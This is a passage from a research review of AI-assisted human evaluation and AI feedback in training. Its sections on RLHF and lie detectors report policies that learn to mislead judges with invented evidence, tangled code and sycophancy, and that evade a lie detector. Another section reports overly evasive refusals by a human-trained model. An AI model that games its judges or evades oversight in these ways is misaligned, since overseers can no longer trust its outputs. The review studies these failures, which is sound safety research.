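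Whether such advice pays off depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is a, the change in accuracy is

a × (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when the AI is wrong)

The AI is right 60.5% of the time (a = 0.605). With a gain of about 15 points when it is right and a loss of about 16 when it is wrong, people's accuracy improves by only 2 or 3 points overall. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the gain and loss stayed the same, the improvement would be about 12 points. But on sentences where the AI is that reliable, it is already more accurate than people, so there is little reason to ask them. Routing those sentences to the AI leaves people with the ones where a persuasive verdict is most likely to mislead them.

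Quotations with search results were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that people had no verdict to copy, so they had to reach their own conclusion. Jain and colleagues also suggest that the AI may have found good evidence but reasoned badly from it, in which case the quotations would still be useful when the verdict was wrong. Search results alone gave people more to read and took them the longest, but did not help.

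The two opposing reports resembled a single round of debate. They did not cause over-reliance, but they did not help either. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of the ten conditions. The AI had no training in arguing for both sides. The display was also twice as long as any other, so people may have ignored much of it.

### Why the benefit faded

The researchers needed more ratings per sentence to obtain the 91.3% figure, so they reopened the quotations display to everyone who had taken part before. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individuals were now right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%. The comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first round, when participants had less practice, so the difference between the two figures reflects practice as well as evidence.

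Practice seems to have mattered a great deal. By a later round, people without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences. Sending the uncertain sentences to people and taking the majority answer raised this to 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% when people saw the quotations, an insignificant difference. By this round, the display with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

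Practised fact-checkers can probably find good evidence themselves, so the AI's quotations help them less. They are also more often right without the AI, so following a wrong verdict is more likely to turn a correct answer into an error. A critic's measured benefit to new labellers may therefore not last as they gain experience, and developers would have to keep testing the display on the people who use it.

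Routing worked more reliably than the displays. It beat the AI alone in every round, whether or not people had help. However, the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

### Newer studies find less benefit

Two 2026 studies, both led by Jain, tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions about general knowledge, long texts, factual accuracy and deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 68.9% of the main test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for the human majority. Routing uncertain questions to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably.

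People could have corrected the AI on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Routing's success in the fact-checking study therefore depended on a confidence score that tracked accuracy, and developers cannot assume they will have one on other tasks.

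On questions where the AI's confidence was low, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a clearer loss. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, a majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of items, the majority was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between the two would have reached 78.0%.

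The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons but no confidence figures. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Accuracy of the human majority | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
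| All items, divided task | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong, candidate answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong, divided task | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. When they saw the candidate answers, the share of all items on which they were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. People also rarely chose a correct alternative when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong, doing so only 11% of the time on the items about lying. Hiding Sonnet's ranking and confidence did not solve the problem.

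The results on unsafe plans are especially relevant to training because approving an unsafe plan is a false acceptance. Without help, people judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly. Accuracy fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided task, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Both kinds of help therefore made people more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

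Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish that the help caused the changes. On some factual questions, the assistants could not search the web, but the versions of the models used for comparison could. The two methods also supply answers or parts of answers, whereas a critic points out flaws. They are closer to the displays with verdicts in the fact-checking study than to the quotations, and the drop in corrections resembles the effect of those displays.

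Smaller studies of AI reviews also point to limited benefits:

- *Code review.* *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers found more minor problems when they had an AI review, but no more serious ones. They did not save time either.
- *Teaching videos.* In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they often noticed an error without changing their rating.
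- *Scientific papers.* *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who worked from the same AI critique gave a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

Four ratings are weak evidence, but they illustrate a risk for any system that combines several human votes. If everyone reads the same critique, they can all make the same error, which a majority vote cannot remove. The quotations in the fact-checking study do not seem to have caused this problem, since the majority there was still more than nine points more accurate than the average individual.

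Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. A person can therefore add more new information than a second model, if the person has not already adopted the first model's answer. The researchers suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice.

### Why keep human judges if the AI is more accurate?

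In the fact-checking study, replacing all the unassisted people with the AI would have raised accuracy by 7 points. Jain and colleagues still argue for keeping people involved, partly because people may retain different strengths from the AI even if it is better on average. A policy that learns to exploit the AI's weaknesses might then fail to fool a judge that combines the two, but only while people's errors stay different from the AI's.

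They also argue that people are the source of information about human values. An AI may predict what people want in familiar situations, but values change, and in a completely new situation somebody would still have to ask people what they want. This argument applies to questions of preference and gives no reason to prefer a human verdict on whether a program has a bug or a sentence is true.

The last part of their case is that a sufficiently capable AI judge might deliberately sabotage the process, for example by approving outputs that serve its own aims. People can do this too, but societies have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. This argument would hold even if the AI were more accurate on every test, because a model that intended sabotage might behave well during testing. But it depends on people being able to detect the sabotage,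 and the studies above suggest that an AI assistant could make that harder.

When Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented the work on an online forum, a commenter challenged their claim that people are "definitionally" accurate about human values. The commenter argued that people give different answers to the same question in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection, which would be a paradox if human answers were always accurate. The commenter added that improving human judgement would not fix this, because people's conclusions also depend on arbitrary things such as what they have recently read or how someone frames an argument. The commenter proposed that AI should instead learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency.

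The commenter added that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, and that a sufficiently capable AI could predict the committee's decision. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not need to meet. A real meeting might even be riskier, since the AI could manipulate the people in the room.

Bridgers replied for the research team that "accurate" had been a misleading word. The team was claiming that a value counts as a human value only if people hold it, even if it is hard to find out which values they hold. A quick choice between two answers may be a poor way to find out. Bridgers suggested that selected and trained people could instead discuss a series of questions, and an AI would draft a constitution from their discussion, with examples of how it would apply. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI would point out inconsistencies in their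 criticisms.

Bridgers asked how anyone would know whether the AI had forecast the committee correctly. Checking the forecast would require human input, at least at first and again as values change. Bridgers accepted that people could be less involved if the checks showed that the AI was accurate, but warned that a model might behave differently once it was in use.

The reply gives good reasons for having people define values and check AI judges, but weaker ones for having them label every training example. If an AI predicted human verdicts well, people could test it on a sample and let it label the rest. The disagreement is then about how large the sample must be and whether a deceptive model could pass the test.

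Other research supports the commenter's point about inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent labellers reversed the majority's view of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers secretly swapped people's stated preferences, and the people did not notice. Reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change on the usual tests. The paper also cautions against simply replacing human judges with AI judges, because the models it tested relied on superficial cues when trying to detect swaps.

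## Can a model in training learn to game human judges too?

The studies of human accuracy used fixed sets of outputs, but training changes the outputs. A policy trained on human approval may learn to make the mistakes that human judges tend to miss, so the judges may become less accurate than they were before training.

### Training on imitations of human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a widely cited experiment on this effect, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for difficult algorithm problems. The researchers could check both models' outputs because readers without a time limit had already determined the correct options, and the programming problems had an average of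 34 tests each.

The researchers scored the policies' outputs automatically during training, without human judges. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This rule imitated human checkers, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its rewards correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

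Once training was finished, thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after it, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, reward model trained on similar answers | Questions, reward model trained on chatbot comparisons | Programs |
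|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of human verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so people approved more outputs without getting better ones. In one setting, they ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed. The last row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. On these problems, people found the trained model's mistakes harder to spot.

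The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were more tangled, so evaluators had trouble finding the fault by reading and relied on their tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. On the questions, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. A critic might have helped by writing harder tests for the programs and checking the answers' quotations against the passage.

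Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the effect came from flaws in the imitation rewards, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering policy rarely had enough text to determine the right answer. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average passage had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

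When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with this code, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model that could fit the longer text, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, so most of the improvement came from the full text.

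Wen and colleagues said that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often cannot read everything either. This justifies withholding text from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the policy. A hurried labeller may well skip most of a passage, but developers who want correct answers would normally let the policy read all of it.

The critique leaves part of the original result intact. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder fault whose effect they did not measure. The human evaluators in the original study also had the whole passage, and the trained model's arguments still misled them more often. So a policy can learn persuasive habits from a weak imitation of human judgement, and those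 habits can mislead real people. But the experiment gives little idea of how often this happens when the policy can earn the reward honestly. As in the earlier deference example, a policy gains most from gaming the judge when honest work earns the least reward. Developers can avoid shortening the text by accident, but they will still set problems that a policy cannot yet solve.

Misleading language can also increase along with approval. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. On a marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). On a test of political neutrality, the increases were smaller, about 4% to 10%.

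### The GPT-4o update

Human approval has also contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

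*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the use of more recent data, weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separates the effects, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

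Pre-release testing did not stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial, much like the new reward signal, measured whether users were pleased, so it was unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

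By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its later account announced changes to the release process:

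- OpenAI would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if user trials went well.
- Expert testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

Most of these measures check the finished model. They can detect a policy that has learned to please its judges, but they do not remove the incentive to do so.

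Chandna and colleagues stress that ChatGPT users differ from paid labellers, and accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. Users rate conversations about their own ideas or problems, so they have a personal reason to enjoy agreement. A critic would probably help less here than with code, because someone who gives flattery a thumbs-up may have already noticed that it is flattery, and pointing it out might not change the rating.

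### A lie detector that advises the labeller

The closest controlled test of an AI adviser in training uses a lie detector instead of a critic. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie, meaning an answer that contradicts those facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the lie is that nothing has.

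The detector is a simple classifier that reads the starting model's internal activity as that model processes an answer. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, with their true labels, and used it to screen the rest. When it flags an answer, an expensive labeller who can recognise lies reviews the answer. Otherwise, a cheap labeller who prefers lies decides alone.

Both labellers are simulated. A fixed rule gives 2 points to a lie that the detector misses, 1 point to a truthful answer and −1 to a lie that it flags. If the lie has s points, the probability that the rule prefers it to the truthful answer is

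e^s / (e^s + e^1)

This comes to 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula gives 12%.) A reward model learns from the resulting choices, and the policy then trains against the reward model with GRPO, so the policy never receives the detector's output directly.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labelled pairs without using a reward model or having the policy write new answers. The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts. The detection rate is the share of lies that the detector flagged during labelling. For comparison, the original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers.

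| Training method | Detection rate | Policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Telling lies at random would not have helped a policy, even with the weaker detector. At a detection rate of 57%, a randomly chosen lie beats the truth in 0.57 × 12% + 0.43 × 73% of comparisons, or about 38%. But almost all of the GRPO policy's answers scored below the threshold at which the detector raised a flag. The reward model had picked up the detector's blind spots from the labels, and the policy had learned to exploit them. Using an adviser only during labelling therefore does not stop a policy from learning to evade it.

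The change from honesty to evasion was abrupt. With GRPO, most policies were honest when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, and most answers were lies when it caught fewer than about 70%. One reason is that a good detector leaves few missed lies in the training data, so the reward model has little chance to learn what they look like. Cundy and Gleave doubted that this was the whole explanation, and they also tested a stronger reward model that learned the exact points. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that this model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%. The policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to 90%, so a modest change in the reward model can greatly change the policy.

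The penalty on KL divergence from the starting model mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero, but with a weak one, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. These answers also became repetitive and formulaic, so a real labeller might have noticed a problem. At a detection rate of about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

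With DPO, lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The policy could not try new answers and learn which ones scored well, so it had fewer chances to find the detector's weaknesses. However, methods that let the policy explore usually produce better models, so developers who relied on DPO would probably get a weaker one.

The cost of expert review also limits what this experiment shows. Half of the answers in the data were lies, so a detector that caught 80% of the lies would have sent more than 40% of all answers to the expensive labeller. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that checking the same number of answers at random might have worked as well. The detector has a clear advantage only when lies are less common.

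### Do larger models evade the detector more?

Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) extended the test to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. The labellers were again simulated. The same drift penalty lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts, so the researchers adjusted the penalty during training to keep every model's KL divergence close to 0.15.

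Larger models told fewer undetected lies. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was clear for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, but less certain below that. The researchers ran few experiments on the largest model.

Model size had two opposing effects. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies, which encouraged the policy to lie. But larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the drift limit kept them close to that starting point. The two effects were about equally strong in most of the researchers' statistical comparisons, although these cannot prove what caused the lying. The favourable trend may therefore depend on an honest starting model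 and a tight limit on drift. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that very aggressive training runs may drift further than theirs did.

Detectors also worked less well on unfamiliar text. At high detection rates, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. Detectors trained on a different data set also raised many false alarms. For Qwen models, they flagged more than 30% of truthful answers at a detection rate of 90%. Wen and colleagues had found that a similar type of detector was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own trained model. A policy's answers change throughout training, so developers would probably have to retrain a detector regularly.

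In one version of the scheme, nobody reviews the flagged answers, so a flag counts against an answer even if the flag is wrong. This is close to using the detector as the reward, although a reward model still comes between the detector and the policy. At detection rates of 90% or more, undetected lies made up roughly 10–20% of answers with or without the expert reviewer. The reviewer saw only flagged answers, so they could correct false alarms but not catch lies the detector missed. Human contractors who worked with CriticGPT had a similar weakness.

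### What the simulated labellers leave out

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy for many steps on labels from people who had a critic's help. Such a test would be expensive because each way of presenting the critic's advice would need its own labels and training run.

The lie-detector experiments can model how an adviser's mistakes reach the policy through the labels and the reward model, but they are less informative about how human labellers would behave. The simulated cheap labeller usually prefers an undetected lie, however clumsy, and never learns from experience. Real people might notice formulaic answers, discuss them with each other and become harder to fool. But a real expert might accept more flagged lies than the simulated expert does, especially on subjects where the truth is hard to establish. Every comparison in these experiments is also between a lie and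 a truthful answer, whereas real labellers often choose between two flawed answers or two good ones.

The detector also differs from a critic in that it gives the labeller only a warning, with no reasons to test or rely on too much.

Wen and colleagues tested real people, but these people had no critic to advise them, and their verdicts were not used in training. The study therefore cannot show whether new labels during training would have helped. OpenAI used feedback from real users to train the GPT-4o update, but it changed several things at once, and those users had no critic either.

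An invented example shows why the missing human data matters. Suppose a critic finds 90% of bad answers and labellers act on 75% of its warnings. The warnings then lead labellers to reject about 68% of bad answers, which is below the 70% at which policies in the lie-detector experiments mostly lied. If labellers ignore warnings at random, the policy has no pattern to exploit and the result may be less serious. But if they regularly dismiss warnings about errors that are slow to check, the policy can learn to make that kind of error. Researchers would therefore need to record which warnings people dismiss, as well as how many.

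## How well does AI feedback work as a reward?

In the lie-detector experiments, the AI system only influenced a labeller's choice. Since 2022, developers have also let a model make the choice itself. In several experiments, this kind of AI feedback trained a policy about as well as human feedback, provided that training stopped at a good point. These experiments do not establish that the feedback stays reliable when a policy trains against it for a long time.

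### Constitutional AI: a critic that prompts rewrites

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a model to refuse harmful requests and explain its objections, without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model they had trained, using human feedback, only to be helpful, so it tended to assist with anything. They then assembled 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a language model the rest.

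One prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers told the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and it advised against the plan. The model went through four such rounds for each prompt, with principles from a list of 16. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. To keep it useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

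The first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed less. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, small models produced more harmful text, but large models did almost as well as they did with the critique.

Many critiques were also wrong or exaggerated. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, and the model's third rewrite described theft as illegal and unethical. The next critique was that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user had not mentioned children. The fourth rewrite left out that theft is illegal. The omission did little harm, but it shows how a mistaken critique can change the text a policy learns to imitate. The researchers kept critiques in their method partly because written reasons may make the model's decisions easier to inspect.

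### The same method as a source of reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model read both answers and one of 16 principles, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical and polite person would give. It then picked A or B. The label was the probability it gave to each letter, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it to train the policy. People also wrote the principles and judged the final models.

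In Constitutional AI, the critic's comments shape a text for the policy to copy, and its choices affect the reward. The critic sometimes writes out its reasoning before it chooses, but the policy never receives that reasoning.

Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons between the models' answers. After the first stage, the model was less harmful than the one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. After reinforcement learning with AI feedback, it was less harmful than the model trained on human labels at any given level of helpfulness. The AI-trained models almost never gave evasive answers, whereas the human-trained model often refused to discuss sensitive subjects.

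The comparison was not quite fair to human feedback. When the researchers collected harmlessness labels from crowdworkers, they had not told them to mark down evasive answers, and the workers often rewarded such answers. For the final comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question whenever two answers were equally harmless. The human-trained model was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it had learned, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this lowered its score. Their result is good evidence that developers can change a policy's behaviour by rewriting a few principles instead of collecting new labels, but weaker evidence that the AI's judgements were better than people's.

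### Over-training and softer labels

Bai and colleagues found that models trained on AI feedback for too long were sometimes too harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added the same reassurance to almost every reply. When a user asked whether white people were superior to other races, the model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The reward model may well rate an answer as kinder when it includes a sentence like this, whatever the question was.

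To reduce these habits, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and used all 16 principles across the labels instead of relying on one. They also made the labels less confident. A feedback model that reasons before choosing usually commits to one answer and gives it a probability close to 1, so they limited these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

The effect of the limit follows from how a reward model learns. If the reward model scores answer A higher than answer B by a gap g, its predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

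1 / (1 + e^(−g))

The gap has to be about 4.6 to match a label of 0.99, but only about 0.4 to match a label of 0.6. The limited label still favours the same answer, but the policy can gain much less from moving to an extreme. The drawback is that clear and marginal cases end up with nearly the same label.

Without the limit, the policies learned to give more extreme answers. Limits of 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and the tighter ones helped more. Bai and colleagues judged most of these changes by reading samples, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

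Human feedback caused a similar problem. Late in training, crowdworkers rated the model trained on human feedback as more harmful than before, and the researchers suspect that it had become increasingly evasive. It had apparently learned this because earlier crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, though later ones disliked them.

### AI and human labels under the same conditions

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. They trained pairs of policies in the same way, except that one policy's reward model learned from existing human labels and the other's from AI labels. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless ones. They used the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 language model for the policies and the largest to produce the AI labels.

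The AI judge was biased towards answers in certain positions. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, the largest model still chose the same position in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. They therefore showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

People did the final evaluation. For the first two tasks, three people ranked the different policies' answers to each item by quality. The baseline is the model before reinforcement learning. The adjusted figures are estimates of how often each policy would win if both answers were the same length.

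| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful answers | Helpful answers, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

AI feedback and human feedback did about equally well, but on the third task people rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the baseline. More than half of the apparent improvement in summaries came from length. Both trained policies wrote summaries about a quarter longer than the baseline's, and people tended to prefer longer ones. On a fourth data set, neither kind of feedback produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers corrected for length.

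On new pairs of summaries, a reward model trained on AI labels agreed with people's preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for one trained on human labels, but the final policies were equally good. In another test, the reward model that agreed with people more often (77.9% against 74.2%) produced the worse policy. A reward model's accuracy on fixed examples therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in training, as was also the case in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues.

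Even a weak judge's labels could help. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people's choices between summaries only 62.7% of the time, but when it supplied the labels, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the baseline's in 68% of comparisons, or 59% after the length adjustment. Many of its errors may have been close to random and so largely cancelled out. The researchers tried one way of combining human and AI labels, and it brought no improvement over human labels alone.

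### Asking the judge directly

Lee and colleagues also tested a version with no reward model, using the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge. During training, the judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one and then rescaled to between −1 and 1. For example, if the judge gave a 6 a probability of 0.2, a 7 a probability of 0.5 and an 8 a probability of 0.3, the average would be 7.1 before rescaling.

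People preferred this policy's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and its helpful answers 66% of the time. They also preferred the direct-reward policy's summaries to those of a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge 60% of the time, or 56% after the length adjustment.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. A reward model copies its judge imperfectly, so training without the reward model removes a source of error. A reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes. A third possibility is that the direct judge rated one summary at a time, so its strong position bias could not affect the result.

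For helpful answers, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, so the policy improved by training on its own ratings, without a stronger model. The shared blind spots described earlier did not prevent this, but they could still limit how much the policy improves.

### When did training stop?

Lee and colleagues trained each policy for eight passes through the prompts, which comes to roughly 900,000 answers for summaries. To choose which version of each policy to evaluate, they first picked four that had earned high rewards during training. Another AI judge compared these with the baseline, and the researchers read about a dozen examples. They then chose the version that did best on both checks.

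Both kinds of feedback received this treatment, so the comparison between them is fair. But any version that had begun to exploit its reward model could be discarded before the human evaluation. The experiment therefore compares the two kinds at a well-chosen stopping point, and does not show how quickly the results from each would have worsened after that point.

The policies showed small signs of starting to exploit their rewards. After reinforcement learning, summaries often ended with unnecessary full stops or spaces. Lee and colleagues thought this might be reward hacking and removed the extra characters before showing the summaries to people. Several summaries from the AI-feedback policy also ended with the question "How do I get over this?" when the original post had not asked it. The policy trained on human feedback sometimes invented facts, such as an author's age. In a small follow-up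 with 70 examples, people found no significant difference in quality between the two policies' summaries.

The experiment is evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback over a limited amount of training, at least for short texts that people can judge well. To test whether it remains reliable with further training, researchers would have to keep training both policies and have people rate them at regular intervals, without selecting the best versions. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers rate their models at several points in training and saw over-training with both kinds of feedback. One remedy they proposed was to keep retraining the reward model on AI judgements of the policy's latest answers, although this would not correct errors that the AI judge makes consistently.

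### Is a strong judge just a strong teacher?

Some of the success of AI feedback may come from using a stronger model for feedback than for the earlier training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that open-source developers often trained a policy to imitate answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, then used the company's stronger model, GPT-4, to judge the policy's answers. The second step might help mainly because it was the policy's first chance to learn from the stronger model.

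To test this, the researchers trained models from several families, including Llama and Mistral, in two ways on the same prompts. In the usual procedure, they first trained a model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 chose between the model's answer and one from GPT-3.5, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on those choices. In the alternative, they trained the model only to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

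AI feedback improved most models' scores by more than 10 percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well as AI feedback or better for every model. When a model first imitated GPT-4 and then received GPT-4's feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which a policy chooses among 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers fall around the 80th percentile and the policy's around the 40th. Feedback can push the policy towards the best of its own answers, but these are rarely as good as the teacher's. Imitation gives the policy the teacher's answers straight away. The simulation also suggests that feedback would work better than imitation if the policy already produced some answers better than the teacher's, because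 a judge could pick them out and training could make them more common.

The experiment is weakened by using the same model to judge the answers in training and the final results. This should have favoured the policies trained on its feedback. But a judge may also rate text higher when it resembles its own writing, which would favour the policies that imitated it. Human evaluators could have helped separate the two effects.

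Even if the explanation is right, it applies mainly to developers who can copy a stronger model, and a company training the most capable model has none to copy. Lee and colleagues came closer to that situation when they used a single model as both judge and starting policy, and feedback still helped. Their experiment with summaries is less clear. The baseline had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and people preferred the trained policies' summaries to those users' summaries about 80% of the time. The baseline may therefore have had a weak teacher too, though a human one.

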